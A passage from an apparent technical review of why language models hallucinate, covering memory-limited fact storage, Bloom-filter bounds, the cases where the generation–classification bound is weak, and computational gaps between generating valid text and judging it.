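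This doesn't conflict with the reduction, because a model that has lost those facts will misclassify more birthday statements. But the errors are ordinary only in the sense that a standard classification problem sets a lower bound on their rate, and some standard remedies for classification errors could make them worse. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, object that the classification account depends on facts the model has never seen. They and *The Cost of Compression* (2026) both argue that limited memory can produce errors even about facts that were in the training data.

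## Can a model misclassify facts it has already seen?

The arbitrary-facts bound depends on facts, such as birthdays, that are missing from the training data. Guo and Li (ICML 2026) remove that cause of error by studying a setting where every true fact occurs in training and the model may treat every other claim as false. A model with enough memory would make no errors, because it could store a list of the facts and answer "I don't know" to anything not on it. The errors in this setting come from having too little memory for the list.

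### Membership testing and Bloom filters

Guo and Li use the setting that Xu and colleagues later adopted, a large universe of plausible claims in which a random few are true and the model can recognise those only by remembering them. During training, the model receives the set of true claims and stores information about them in its memory, which for a language model means its weights. Later it receives a single claim and returns a confidence score between 0 and 1. Computer scientists call this task membership testing. The memory budget is the number of bits of information that the memory holds about which claims are true. It can be far smaller than the memory itself, since a model's weights also store grammar and much else.

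The best-known tool for approximately checking whether an item is in a set is the Bloom filter, which Burton Bloom invented in 1970. It starts as a row of bits, all set to 0. A fixed scrambling rule, called a hash function, turns any word into a few positions in the row. To store "lemon", the filter might set bits 2, 7 and 11 to 1, and to store "plum", bits 4, 7 and 13. To check a word, it reads the bits at that word's positions. If any of them is 0, the word was never stored. If all are 1, the word was probably stored. But "fig", which was never stored, might have positions 2, 4 and 13, which are all 1 because of the other two words.

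A Bloom filter therefore makes false positives but never false negatives. Bloom's own example was a hyphenation program with a dictionary of 500,000 words, about 90% of which followed simple rules. A filter holding the other 10% could be kept in fast memory and show which words needed a slow disk lookup, and a false positive only caused an unnecessary lookup. A language model's scores can be any number from 0 to 1, and it can reject true claims. Guo and Li therefore analyse a more general filter that allows both intermediate scores and false negatives.

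### How many bits a fact costs

Their theorem measures memory with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For distributions P and Q over scores, it is

KL(P‖Q) = sum over scores x of P(x) · log₂(P(x)/Q(x))

P is the distribution of scores for facts, and Q is the distribution for non-facts. The divergence is zero if P and Q are the same, and large if P often produces scores that Q rarely does. Several pairs of P and Q may satisfy a given limit on errors. The theorem states that when there are many facts and they make up a vanishingly small share of all claims, the memory needed per fact is the smallest divergence among those pairs. No method can use less, and some method comes arbitrarily close.

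Suppose a model must accept every fact and may accept only 1 non-fact in 1,000. Facts always score 1, and non-facts score 1 with probability 0.001 and 0 otherwise. The sum has a single term, log₂(1/0.001), so the model needs 9.97 bits per fact. An ordinary Bloom filter needs about 14.4 bits per fact for the same error rates.

The 9.97 comes from counting memory states. Each state accepts about 1 claim in 1,000, and it is usable for a set of n facts only if it accepts all n. For a random set, the probability of that is about (1/1,000)ⁿ, so covering every possible set takes at least about 1,000ⁿ states. Distinguishing that many states takes n × log₂ 1,000 bits, or about 9.97 bits per fact.

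The number of bits needed per fact doesn't depend on the length or number of claims, provided that facts are much rarer than the tolerated false positives. Birthdays don't meet that condition. Storing one date out of 365 exactly takes 8.5 bits, which is less than the 9.97 bits needed for a record that contains mistakes. An exact list of 15,145 random 15-letter strings takes about 58 bits per string, so tolerating some false positives saves a lot of space.

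### Why some falsehoods score as high as facts

Guo and Li show that when a model has limited memory, neither forgetting some facts nor giving every claim a middling score minimizes its log-loss. Log-loss is −ln x when a true claim gets score x and −ln(1 − x) when a false claim does.

Suppose the model can store 2 bits per fact, and that facts and non-facts carry equal total weight in the loss. Two bits are enough to narrow the universe down to a quarter that contains every fact. Everything outside that quarter can get a score of 0. Inside it, the model can't distinguish facts from non-facts, so they all get the same score, and 0.8 gives the lowest loss. The table compares this with two more cautious strategies.

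| Strategy | Bits per fact | Average log-loss |
|---|---|---|
| Score everything 0.5 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Recognise half the facts (with 1.6% of non-facts) at 0.97, score everything else 0.34 | 2 | 0.51 |
| Score all facts and a quarter of non-facts 0.8, everything else 0 | 2 | 0.31 |

The theorem proves that the best solution always has the form of the last row. All facts get the same score, a fraction q of the non-facts also get that score, and the remaining non-facts get 0. This requires log₂(1/q) bits of memory per fact, so each additional bit per fact halves the fraction of non-facts that get the same score as facts. Giving doubtful non-facts an intermediate score that no fact receives would be pointless, because that score would identify them as false and the model could lower it to 0 without using more memory.

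However, the shared score depends on how the loss weights facts and non-facts. If 1 claim in a million is true and the model accepts every fact and 1 in 1,000 non-facts, only about 1 in 1,000 accepted claims is true. The best shared score is 0.999 if the two groups get equal weight, but about 0.001 if every claim gets equal weight. Guo and Li's result that false claims get high confidence therefore assumes a loss that gives the few facts a large share of the weight. The is-it-valid problem has a similar balance, since half of its examples are valid.

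### The trade-off at any threshold

Raising the threshold does nothing for the optimal model. A cut-off above 0.8 rejects every fact along with the falsehoods, and a lower one keeps the whole group. Other models may be able to trade one kind of error for the other, but a second theorem limits the exchange. If a fraction a of facts and a fraction b of non-facts are accepted, the memory needed per fact is at least

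a · log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) · log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b))

Solving this for b gives the lowest possible false-positive rate for each budget.

| Facts accepted | 2 bits per fact | 5 bits per fact | 10 bits per fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 15% | 1.5% | 0.03% |
| 50% | 1.6% | 0.02% | 0.00002% |

The limit applies to any yes-or-no decision based on what the model has stored, including the threshold classifier in the reduction and a chain of checks that ends in a single score. With a fixed budget, such processing can only trade false positives for false negatives. Eliminating false positives while still accepting some facts would require a number of bits per fact that grows without limit as the universe grows. The formula doesn't determine which error a model should make. A developer who wants to avoid false positives can choose the bottom row, but the model will then fail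 to recognise half of the facts it was taught.

Xu and colleagues derive nearly the same limit in a different way, as a bound on how much one can learn from a model's scores about which claims are true. Guo is an author of both papers, so this isn't fully independent confirmation, but the one-sided case has been in textbooks since 1978.

### Random strings, IDs and ISBNs

Guo and Li first trained three small two-layer Transformers from scratch. The facts were 15,145 random strings of 15 letters, and the non-facts were other random strings. Each training step used all the facts and an equal number of fresh non-facts, and the model learned to output a score for each string. The models had 8,767, 15,145 and 33,085 parameters, or between 0.6 and 2.2 per fact. They varied the weight on facts relative to non-facts from 0.25 to 8.

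Most non-facts scored close to 0, but a visible share scored in the same high range as the facts. To measure efficiency, Guo and Li sorted the scores into 50 bins and calculated the divergence between facts and non-facts, which was about 12% above the theoretical minimum for the losses that the models achieved. In one run with equal weights, the minimum was 1.61 bits per fact. An optimal model at that minimum gives about a third of all random strings the same score as the facts.

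Putting more weight on facts made the models recognise them more reliably, but false positives rose sharply and the information stored per fact fell. The memory budget therefore depends partly on training, and Guo and Li suggest putting more emphasis on rejecting non-facts. The fit was worse when facts had low weight, where the scores for both facts and non-facts spread out instead of gathering at single points. Guo and Li attribute this to the network's architecture.

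They also varied the share of claims that were true. The divergence was 12% to 20% above the minimum when the share was 0.003 or 0.03, and 40% to 45% above it when the share was 0.3. (The paper gives 0.003 as the share in its main runs as well, which can't be right if the universe was all 15-letter strings, since there are about 1.7 × 10²¹ of them.)

The second set of experiments used Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained language model with 2 billion parameters. Guo and Li froze its weights and trained a small add-on, called a LoRA adapter, to recognise 10,000 facts. In one version the facts were random 13-digit IDs. In the other they were real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. The non-facts in that version were invented ISBNs with a real four-digit prefix and a correct check digit. Across twelve runs, the divergence was 14% to 22% above the minimum, and it was no lower for real ISBNs than for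 random IDs. Pretraining made learning faster but didn't noticeably improve the final trade-off.

In one ISBN run, the adapter stored about 3.4 bits per fact. Even if it used that memory perfectly, a model that accepted all 10,000 real ISBNs would also accept about 9% of the invented ones. The adapters stored 0.17 to 0.27 bits per trainable parameter, compared with about 2 for the models trained from scratch, so parameter count can be a poor guide to how much a model can store.

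*The Cost of Compression* covers a different failure, in which the model has to answer and can't reject the question. Each fact links a random name to one of ten labels, so storing it perfectly takes log₂ 10, or 3.32, bits. At 0.32 bits per fact, even an optimal learner answers incorrectly on 65% of the facts it has seen. In tests on models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, adding facts while keeping the adapter the same size raised the error rate on training facts towards the 90% expected from guessing. The error rate on names the models had never seen was close to 90% throughout. Larger adapters delayed the rise in errors on training facts. The models began to fail on rephrased questions before direct ones, so a fact can be stored well enough to answer one wording of a question but not another.

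### How this fits with the reduction

The two accounts blame different shortages.

| | Arbitrary-facts bound | Guo and Li |
|---|---|---|
| True facts missing from training | Some | None |
| Memory | Unlimited | Limited |
| Calibration gap | Weakens the bound | Plays no part |
| Error counted | Generating a falsehood | Accepting a false claim |

The two papers are compatible, since limited memory is one reason a classifier might do badly, and together they give a bound that neither states. Suppose all facts are equally common in the training text and very rare among plausible claims. With 2 bits of memory per fact, any classifier's false-negative and false-positive rates add up to at least about 0.24. The reduction turns that sum into a minimum rate of generated errors, so a well-calibrated model that has seen every fact would still produce falsehoods at least about 24% of the time. With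 10 bits per fact, the minimum falls to about 0.1%.

The answer then depends on how many bits a full-size model has for each fact, which Guo and Li don't measure. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold 16 billion bits, enough for 1.6 billion facts at 10 bits each. Guo and Li argue that the real capacity for arbitrary facts is far smaller, because training methods discourage pure memorisation and because models first use their memory for grammar, reasoning and other regular patterns, which reduce the loss more. As evidence they cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues with 400,000 invented biographies. The largest model, with about 253 million parameters, correctly answered only about 40% of questions about people who appeared four times in training, and a model with 7.2 million parameters made up nearly all its answers.

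Xu and colleagues tested the competition between patterns and facts more directly. They trained Transformers with 0.66 to 18.4 million parameters on 24,704 arbitrary facts and on others that followed from them by rules, such as the rule that a father's mother is a grandmother. They then set the threshold just low enough to accept every true fact and counted the false ones that were also accepted. Models of the same size generally accepted more false facts when they had 6,400 rules to learn instead of 16 or 256, although the number of training facts was the same. Larger models accepted fewer, and with enough parameters they accepted none. In a finite world of facts, then, adding memory can remove the errors that Guo and Li describe, but it would not help with a birthday that was never in the data.

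Guo and Li's experiments also gave the models labelled non-facts and trained them to judge claims, neither of which happens in pretraining. The results support the theorem's account of how limited memory affects a model's judgments of random facts. They don't show how much of a commercial chatbot's hallucination has this cause. Answering that would require an estimate of the chatbot's memory for such facts.

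## When does the bound say little or nothing?

For the 100 birthdays, the bound was within half a percentage point of the true error rate. That example suits the theorem unusually well because each question has one right date and hundreds of wrong ones, and the model spreads its guesses over all of them. Changing any of these features can make the bound zero or negative even though the model still makes errors.

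### Many valid responses

The OpenAI preprint mentions awkward expressions of uncertainty, such as being 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is 7 March. Suppose hedged guesses like this count as valid because they claim almost nothing. There is one for every date, so a birthday question has 367 valid responses (the right date, "I don't know" and 365 hedged guesses) and 364 errors. The valid-to-error ratio is 367/364, or 1.008. A model that guesses evenly among the plain dates is wrong 99.7% of the time, but the lower bound on its error rate is 1 − 1.008, which is negative.

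The bound can be uninformative even if nobody writes a hedged guess, because the ratio counts every valid text, however improbable, whereas the error rate depends on probability.

Once the ratio reaches 1, the bound is uninformative for every model. If the classifier accepts a share FPR of the errors, the model must give each of them a probability above 1/|E|, so p̂(A) is at least FPR. The training distribution puts 1 − FNR on the accepted texts. The calibration gap δ is therefore at least FNR + FPR − 1, and since FNR + FPR is twice the misclassification rate,

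2 · err_iiv − δ ≤ 1

The bound gives no information when the ratio of valid to erroneous replies is 1 or more, because subtracting that ratio leaves zero or less. This can easily happen with open-ended requests. If 900 of the 1,000 plausible replies to a request for a party invitation contain no error, the ratio is 9 and the bound is at most −8. The model could still put most of its probability on the 100 replies that contain errors.

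Long factual texts, however, can have a small ratio of valid texts to errors, because one falsehood makes the whole text an error. Suppose each sentence of a biography has ten acceptable versions and one false one. The ratio is 10 for a single sentence, 0.63 for ten sentences and 0.009 for fifty.

One remedy is to merge responses that mean the same thing. The theorem holds for any finite set, so its elements can be meanings instead of strings. If "I don't know" and all the hedged guesses count as one response, the ratio for a birthday returns to 2/364. The classifier then has to compare the total probability of each merged response with the cut-off, and that total is harder to compute than the probability of one string.

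Kalai and colleagues expect even more hallucinations when people can state a fact in several ways. The arbitrary-facts bound still holds if we merge the wordings of each fact into one response and measure δ on the merged responses. But this gives no reason to expect an increase, because a model that treats all wordings of a date alike is wrong exactly as often as it would be if each date had only one wording.

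### One yes-or-no question among the prompts

In the bound with prompts, the question with the fewest wrong answers sets the cut-off for all the others. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so adding such a question to the 100 birthday questions raises the cut-off to 1. No probability exceeds 1, so the classifier rejects every response. The misclassification rate is then 1/2, δ is 0 and the ratio is 2, so the bound is −1 whether the model is perfect or always wrong.

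The theorem holds for any distribution of prompts, so it also holds for the birthday questions alone. If these make up 99% of all prompts, the model's overall error rate is at least 0.99 × 0.1945, or 0.193, however it answers the rest. For the yes-or-no questions, the multiple-choice bound can apply instead if "I don't know" isn't a valid response.

This remedy requires δ to be small within each group of prompts. Suppose a model puts 0.2 too much probability above the threshold for birthdays and 0.2 too little for equally common questions about dates of death. The two discrepancies cancel when the questions are pooled, but each group has a δ of 0.2. The argument from the training loss still applies if the model can distinguish the groups, because it could then rescale each one separately. Births and deaths are easy to distinguish. Separate rescaling becomes less plausible as the groups shrink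 towards single prompts, since the model would have to determine for each prompt whether it put too much or too little probability above the threshold.

### Errors concentrated on a few answers

As shown earlier, a model that splits its probability between each person's right birthday and one wrong date has a misclassification rate of only 0.14% and a δ of zero. Both figures stay the same if the split is uneven, as long as both dates stay above the cut-off of 1/364. If the right date gets a probability of 0.7 and the wrong one 0.3, the bound is 1/364 − 2/364, which is negative, yet the model gives the wrong date 30% of the time.

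The theorem therefore has no converse. When the ratio is small, a high misclassification rate forces a well-calibrated model to make generation errors, but a low misclassification rate does not guarantee that it makes few. The proof drops the excess probability on accepted errors, which here is almost all of the 0.3.

Checking calibration at other cut-offs would show that this model is miscalibrated. In their supplement, Kalai and colleagues define a calibration gap for every cut-off z between 0 and 1, as the difference between the probabilities that the model and the training distribution give to responses with p̂(r | c) > z.

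| Cut-off z | Model's probability above z | Training distribution's probability above z | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 0.7 and above | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rescaling argument works at a cut-off of 0.5 as well as at 1/364. Making every response above 0.5 more likely would lower the loss from 0.36 towards zero, so a flexible enough model shouldn't stay in this state after pretraining on error-free text.

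The check succeeds only because the model is underconfident. Its first choice of date is always right, but it gives that date a probability of just 0.7. If the first choice were right for 70% of people and the second choice for the other 30%, the gap would be zero at every cut-off. The error rate would then be 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7, or 42%, and the misclassification rate would still be 0.14%. Vempala noted in his talk that any coarsening of a distribution is calibrated to it. Coarsening means sorting texts into groups and replacing each probability with the average for its group. This model does that by grouping first choices together and second choices together, so no calibration test can distinguish its uncertainty from knowledge.

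The bound can also fail to account for a popular misconception, for a similar reason. If 30% of the training text gives the same wrong date, a model that matches the text's distribution exactly is calibrated to it at every cut-off. In the is-it-valid problem, the misconception is one of 364 equally likely errors, so classifying it as valid hardly affects the misclassification rate.

A model's errors can be concentrated enough to make the bound weak even when they are spread over many falsehoods. In the example that illustrated Guo and Li's result, one claim in a million is true, and a limited-memory model accepts every fact and one in 1,000 falsehoods. Its misclassification rate is 0.05%, so the bound guarantees only that its error rate is at least about 0.1%. But if the model generated every claim it accepts with equal probability, 99.9% of its output would be false.

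Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, come closer to a two-way result. They use Kalai and Vempala's earlier setting, which has no prompts, and define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it produces a statement absent from its training data. If everything in the data is true, every false statement is an innovation, so the error rate can't exceed the innovation rate. For example, if all the right birthdays are in the training data, the model that splits its probability 70 to 30 has an innovation rate of 30%, which is also its error rate. They also prove that a model that innovates will hallucinate with high probability if true statements are rare and all unseen statements are equally likely to be true.

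Under the second condition, that result applies only to arbitrary facts. A model that correctly adds two numbers for the first time is also innovating, but it makes no error.

Their paper also identifies a case where one of Kalai and Vempala's original bounds gives no information. Under the same two conditions, its correction term grows with the number of training statements, n. If at most a million statements are true and a trillion are unseen, the correction at 99% confidence is (n + 1)/10,000, which reaches 1 at about 10,000 training statements. Kalai and Vempala had avoided this by also assuming that all unseen statements have the same expected probability, which cuts the correction to 0.0002. Das and Srivastava avoid it without that assumption. The newer reduction doesn't have this problem because it doesn't depend on n.

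### Partial knowledge and the choice of plausible texts

A model that narrowed Kalai's birthday only to autumn, and assigned equal probability to the 91 dates from September to November, would be wrong 98.9% of the time. But its classifier would correctly reject the 274 dates outside autumn, so its misclassification rate would be only 12%. The table shows how quickly the bound weakens as a model rules out wrong dates while keeping the right one.

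| Dates remaining | Misclassification rate | Lower bound | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 365 | 50% | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| 300 | 41% | 81.6% | 99.7% |
| 91 | 12% | 24.2% | 98.9% |
| 30 | 4% | 7.4% | 96.7% |
| 2 | 0.1% | None | 50% |

As with the labelled wrong dates, a little knowledge helps the classifier far more than the generator. This lends some support to a doubt raised in *Discussion of Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Haupt, 2025), a set of slides for a session at Stanford. Haupt accepts that Kalai and his co-authors made a good case that δ and the ratio are small, but finds their claim that classification is hard less clearly convincing. Kalai and his co-authors prove that claim for facts with no pattern. When a model knows something about a subject, whether classification is hard depends on which errors the test includes.

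Anyone applying the theorem can change the misclassification rate without changing the model, by adding errors to the set of plausible answers. Suppose the set for a birthday question also includes 3,276 impossible dates, such as 40 March, which the model never produces. There are now 3,640 errors, ten times as many as before, so the classifier's cut-off falls to 1/3,640. A model that knows nothing about the birthday still gives each real date a probability of 1/365, so the classifier now accepts all the real dates. These include the correct answer and a tenth of the errors. The lower bound drops from 99.5% to just under 10%, although the model's answers are the same. The bound also subtracts the ratio of valid answers to errors, which is now ten times smaller, but this offsets very little of the drop.

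The extension to nonsensical texts deals with this. If the impossible dates go into the nonsense group N, which counts towards the error rate but has no weight in D, the cut-off returns to 1/364 and the bound to 99.5%.

The proof changes only slightly: probability missing from valid texts below the threshold may now end up on nonsense as well as on errors, and the error rate counts both. This step doesn't require the texts in N to be nonsense, so N could also contain sensible errors. Every such choice gives a true lower bound, as long as E isn't empty.

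For the model that knows only the season, putting the 274 dates outside autumn into N leaves 90 errors. The cut-off rises to 1/90, just above the 1/91 that the model gives each autumn date, so the classifier rejects them all. The bound becomes 1 − 2/90, or 97.8%, compared with an actual error rate of 98.9%. For a model with 30 dates remaining, the same change raises the bound from 7.4% to 93.1%.

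The change doesn't help when only two dates remain, because a single error in E makes the ratio 2. It also requires knowing which errors the model tends to misclassify as valid. Without that knowledge, a misclassification rate measured on random errors may be of little use for predicting how often the model will be wrong.

### Near misses, hidden meanings and long answers

One limitation the preprint lists is that it does not distinguish large errors from small ones. Suppose one model guesses evenly among the right birthday and the three dates on either side of it. Its error rate is 86%, but it is never more than three days off. Another model gives the right date half the time and a date six months away the other half. Its error rate is only 50%, but many users would prefer the first model.

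Long answers raise the same difficulty, and the preprint acknowledges that degrees of hallucination would be more natural for a request such as a biography. Suppose two models write biographies with ten claims each. One makes a single false claim in every biography. The other gets every claim wrong in one biography out of ten and makes no errors in the rest. Both average one false claim per biography, but their error rates are 100% and 10%.

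The error rate also becomes less sensitive to the accuracy of individual claims as texts get longer. If a biography makes 20 claims, each with an independent 20% chance of being false, it has a 98.8% chance of containing an error. Halving the chance for each claim, a large improvement, lowers this figure only to 87.8%. A bound close to 100% for long texts may therefore be correct but not very useful.

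The preprint suggests extending the framework to questions whose intended meaning is hidden, like the one about phones. The multiple-choice bound already covers a simple version, in which the prompt includes what the user meant and we consider only models that ignore that part. Suppose 60% of users mean mobile phones, 40% mean landlines, and an answer about one is wrong for the other. The best classifier that ignores the user's meaning accepts the mobile answer, rejects the landline answer, and has a misclassification rate of 0.4. With two choices the factor in the bound is 1, so every such model errs at least 40% of the time, and a model that always answers about mobiles errs exactly 40% of the time.

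The lower bound on errors disappears if a clarifying question such as "Which kind of phone?" counts as a valid response, because a model could then ask one every time. A simple choice between answering and saying "I don't know" leaves out other ways to signal uncertainty, and the preprint lists asking questions, omitting details and hedging among them.

### When users ask different questions

The bound with prompts assumes that the training text consists of dialogues whose prompts come from the same distribution as the users' questions. Kalai and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic but say that we may expect even higher error rates when it fails. They don't prove this, and whether it is true depends on how the users' questions differ from the training prompts.

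The original birthday model is wrong 19.9% of the time when users ask about all 100 people equally often. If half of their questions concern the 20 unfamiliar people, the error rate rises to 49.9%, which is consistent with the reply. But if 95% of questions concern the familiar people, perhaps because they are famous, the rate falls to 5.0%, well below the bound of 19.45% calculated for the training prompts. The reply therefore fails when users ask more often about matters that the training text covers well.

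The inequality still holds when the prompts change, since μ can be the distribution of users' questions, but its supporting arguments fail. A small δ on the training prompts doesn't guarantee a small δ on others. The singleton rate estimates how often a new training example concerns an unseen fact, and users may ask about such facts at a different rate. If a question never occurs in the training text, δ is also undefined until someone decides what answers the training distribution would have contained, including how often they would have been abstentions.

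The preprint gives a similar reply about errors in the training text, and Das and Srivastava write that the conclusions from their simplified setting would at least hold in more realistic settings and might become stronger. This argument is more convincing for false training text than for changed prompts, because a model that matches its training text will repeat the text's falsehoods and also guess where facts are missing.

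Long answers can break the assumption that prompts match the training distribution, even when users' questions do. One way to count false claims individually is to treat the text so far as the prompt and the next claim as the response. After the first claim, the prompt includes the model's own output. If the model begins a chemist's biography by calling the chemist a painter, it must continue from an opening that never occurs in error-free text. The bound for single claims relies on δ being small for such openings, but training on error-free text gives no reason to expect that.

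## Is generating valid text really harder than judging it?

The bound can be weak for a particular task, but the comparison behind it is meant to be general. The OpenAI preprint describes generating valid text as "in some sense harder" than answering yes-or-no questions about validity. The theorem makes this precise for error rates, provided the model is calibrated. It doesn't cover what happens when somebody asks a chatbot whether an answer is right, and it doesn't cover computing time. Theorists have found some tasks where generating takes far longer than judging and others where judging takes far longer.

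### From a good generator to a good classifier

The preprint's explanation is that generating a response implicitly requires deciding whether each candidate response is valid. That isn't true of the model that always abstains, which is why the *Nature* version limits the claim to calibrated models. Rearranging the bound without prompts shows what such a model provides:

err_iiv ≤ ½ · (err + |V|/|E| + δ)

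If a model of the 100 birthdays has a generative error rate of 4% and a δ of 0.01, its threshold classifier mislabels at most 2.8% of the is-it-valid examples. A good calibrated generator can therefore also be used as a good classifier.

A model can classify validity accurately and still generate many errors. The model that split its probability between each person's correct birthday and one wrong date had a misclassification rate of 0.14% but a generation error rate of 50%.

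One could instead build a new generator by rejection sampling, which draws texts at random until the classifier accepts one. With a perfect classifier for the 100 birthdays, this takes 183 draws on average and never produces an error. If the classifier accepts all 200 valid texts and also 1% of the 36,400 errors, its misclassification rate is only 0.5%, but 65% of the generator's outputs are wrong (364 of the 564 accepted texts). Rejection sampling is also impractical for longer texts, even with a perfect classifier. If a text had to state ten such facts and the classifier could check only complete texts, the search would take about 4 × 10²² draws.

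The two tasks can also be compared by how much data they need. *PAC Learning to Sample* (Kalavasis, Li and Zampetakis, 2026) considers a class of possible rules for which texts are valid. One such rule is that a Python program is valid if it compiles. The learner sees valid texts drawn uniformly at random and has to produce a generator whose distribution is within ε of the true one in total variation distance. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of texts. The generator's error rate and calibration gap are therefore each at most ε.

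The number of examples required depends on d, the class's Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension (the largest number of texts that its rules can label in every possible way). Ignoring logarithmic factors, about d/ε valid texts are enough. From the rules that fit these examples, the learner picks the one that labels the fewest texts valid, since a rule that labels every text valid would fit them too. The number of labelled examples needed to learn to classify also grows in proportion to d, so by this measure generating is hardly harder than judging.

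The result depends on all valid texts being equally common, which isn't true of real language. Suppose a learner already knows which million sentences are valid, but not how often people use each one. It needs no data to judge validity, but it would need at least on the order of a million examples to match the frequencies closely. Those examples would make its output more like human writing but wouldn't prevent any errors, because it could already avoid errors by picking uniformly at random from the million sentences.

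### Generating without knowing the language

In 2024, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan published a result that seems to contradict the reduction. In their model, called generation in the limit, an opponent secretly chooses a language, meaning any infinite set of strings, from a collection that the learner knows. The opponent then reveals the language's strings one at a time, eventually showing all of them. After each one, the learner has to produce a string from the language that the opponent hasn't shown yet, and it succeeds if it makes only finitely many errors. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a learner can succeed for every countable collection, meaning one whose languages can be arranged in a numbered list.

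Identifying the language, by contrast, is impossible for most interesting collections, as Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell (2026) note in *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations*. This result goes back to work by Mark Gold in 1967 and Dana Angluin in 1980. A learner that could identify the language could also judge any string, so generating appears to be easier than judging.

For example, suppose each language contains all whole numbers up to some limit, plus every multiple of 1,000, except for one language that contains all whole numbers. The opponent can prevent the learner from ever identifying the language. It reveals 1, 2, 3 and so on until the learner guesses "all whole numbers". It then reveals only multiples of 1,000 until the learner guesses the limit where the counting stopped, and then goes back to counting. Because the opponent switches whenever the learner's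 guess is right, the learner either settles on a wrong guess or never settles.

Generating, however, is trivial. The learner can output any multiple of 1,000 that hasn't appeared yet and be correct whichever language the opponent chose. It never has to output 7,001, so it doesn't need to determine whether that number belongs to the language.

The reduction rules out this strategy by requiring calibration. Suppose 0.1% of training texts are multiples of 1,000 and a model generates nothing else. Its classifier rejects the other 99.9% of valid examples, so its false-negative rate is 0.999, but the calibration error δ is also 0.999. The two terms cancel, so an error rate of zero is consistent with the theorem. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's learner, like the model that always abstains, avoids errors by staying within a part of the language where it is safe.

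The conflict therefore depends on whether a generator has to cover the language. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) notes that Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm can produce a vanishing share of the target language. A later algorithm by Kleinberg and Fan Wei covers at least half of the target for every countable collection. No algorithm can guarantee more, because the generator can't repeat examples the opponent has already given. Generation loses its advantage over judging if it has to include everything valid, because full coverage is as hard as identification, a result Strauss and colleagues attribute to earlier work.

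Allowing some errors makes wider coverage possible. Strauss and colleagues let the generator make infinitely many errors, as long as the share of errors in its output falls to zero. If the opponent permanently withholds almost the whole language, their guarantee approaches full coverage, while the best previous guarantee for generators that eventually stop making errors falls to almost no coverage.

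Uncountable collections, which are too large to put in a numbered list, can be much harder to generate from. Panigrahi and colleagues construct one for which an opponent can stop any given algorithm from ever producing a correct string. For every error rate above zero, they also find a collection that an algorithm can generate from at that rate but no lower. In these cases, an algorithm can't avoid errors by keeping to a safe part of the language.

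None of these theorems limits how long the learner may take before its errors stop or become rare. In practice, both generating and judging must finish in a reasonable time.

### When computing time is limited

*On the Learnability of Discrete Distributions* (Kearns, Mansour and colleagues, 1994) distinguishes two kinds of program for representing a distribution, a generator that turns random bits into samples and an evaluator that takes a text and returns its probability. A base model is a generator because it can draw words one at a time, and it is also the evaluator that the threshold classifier needs because it can multiply the probabilities of a text's words together.

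Some distributions have an efficient generator but probably no efficient evaluator. In one example, each light in a row is connected to hidden coins and comes on if at least one of them lands heads. A light connected to three coins stays off one time in eight, so an algorithm can infer the number of coins from how often the light is off. It can then work out all the connections by looking at small groups of lights together, and generate the patterns perfectly. But when lights can have three or more coins, calculating the exact probability of a given pattern can be as hard as counting the solutions to a logical formula, which nobody knows how to do efficiently.

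Another of their examples uses a number N that is the product of two large secret primes. A number counts as a square if it is the remainder when some perfect square is divided by N. Cryptographers assume that nobody without the primes can efficiently tell squares from certain non-squares. Each distribution produces a square with some fixed probability and one of these non-squares otherwise. Multiplying a number from the sample by a random square gives a new number of the same kind. A program can therefore store its sample and keep producing squares and non-squares in nearly the right proportions, without being able to tell which are which.

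This becomes a validity problem if each text is a list of ten numbers that pass the easy tests for being a square, and a list is valid only if all ten are squares. About half of the numbers that pass are squares, so about one list in 1,024 is valid and the valid-to-error ratio is about 1/1,023. Anyone can write valid lists by squaring ten random numbers. This generator makes no errors and its δ is zero, so by the theorem its threshold classifier mislabels at most 0.05% of examples. But running that classifier would mean telling squares from non-squares, so the theorem guarantees that a good classifier exists without guaranteeing that anyone can use it.

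A base model's probabilities are easy to compute, so the classifier can always be used. If training could efficiently produce a base model that wrote these lists with the right probabilities, anyone could use those probabilities to break the cryptographic assumption. So if the assumption is correct, no base model can efficiently learn from examples to write the lists with the right probabilities, even though a short program can.

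Some models reason or use tools before answering. For example, a model could square ten random numbers with a calculator and list the results. The probability of such a model's final answer is a sum over every chain of reasoning that could have led to it, which is usually infeasible to calculate. The OpenAI preprint applies its analysis to reasoning models too, and the inequality holds for their final answers, but the threshold classifier, which needs this probability, may be impossible to run in practice.

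Judging is easier than generating when the valid texts are digitally signed messages. The holder of a secret key attaches a signature to each message, and anyone can check it with a public key. If a model is trained on signed messages, judging a new one only requires running this check, but generating one requires forging a signature. In the preprint's encryption example, by contrast, both tasks are infeasible. Two years after the paper by Kearns and his co-authors, Naor's *Evaluation May Be Easier Than Generation* described a class of distributions for which a learner can efficiently find an evaluator but not a generator.

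The same gap appears for simpler rules than signature schemes. In *Learning from satisfying assignments* (2015), De, Diakonikolas and Servedio study learners that see random strings satisfying an unknown rule and have to generate more. An efficient algorithm exists if the rule is a weighted vote, which adds up points for each feature and accepts totals above a cut-off. If the rule is a list of conditions that each require at least one of two bits to be 1, efficient algorithms can learn to classify strings. But learning to generate valid strings for these rules takes nearly exponential time if certain signature schemes are secure.

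De and colleagues trace the difference to how each task counts errors. If one string in a billion satisfies a rule, a classifier that always answers "no" is wrong on only one random string in a billion, but it doesn't help find a string that satisfies the rule. A generator's accuracy has to be measured relative to the few valid strings. The is-it-valid problem is partway between the two. Half of its examples are valid, so always answering "no" is wrong half the time, but false positives are still measured as a share of the huge number of invalid strings. This is why a classifier that accepted 1% of wrong birthday statements seemed accurate but performed badly when used to generate them.

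Their solution is to narrow the search in stages, starting with a set that contains nearly all the valid strings and isn't too much larger than it needs to be. Kalavasis and colleagues give a new way to find this set:

- Find any rule in the class that fits the valid examples.
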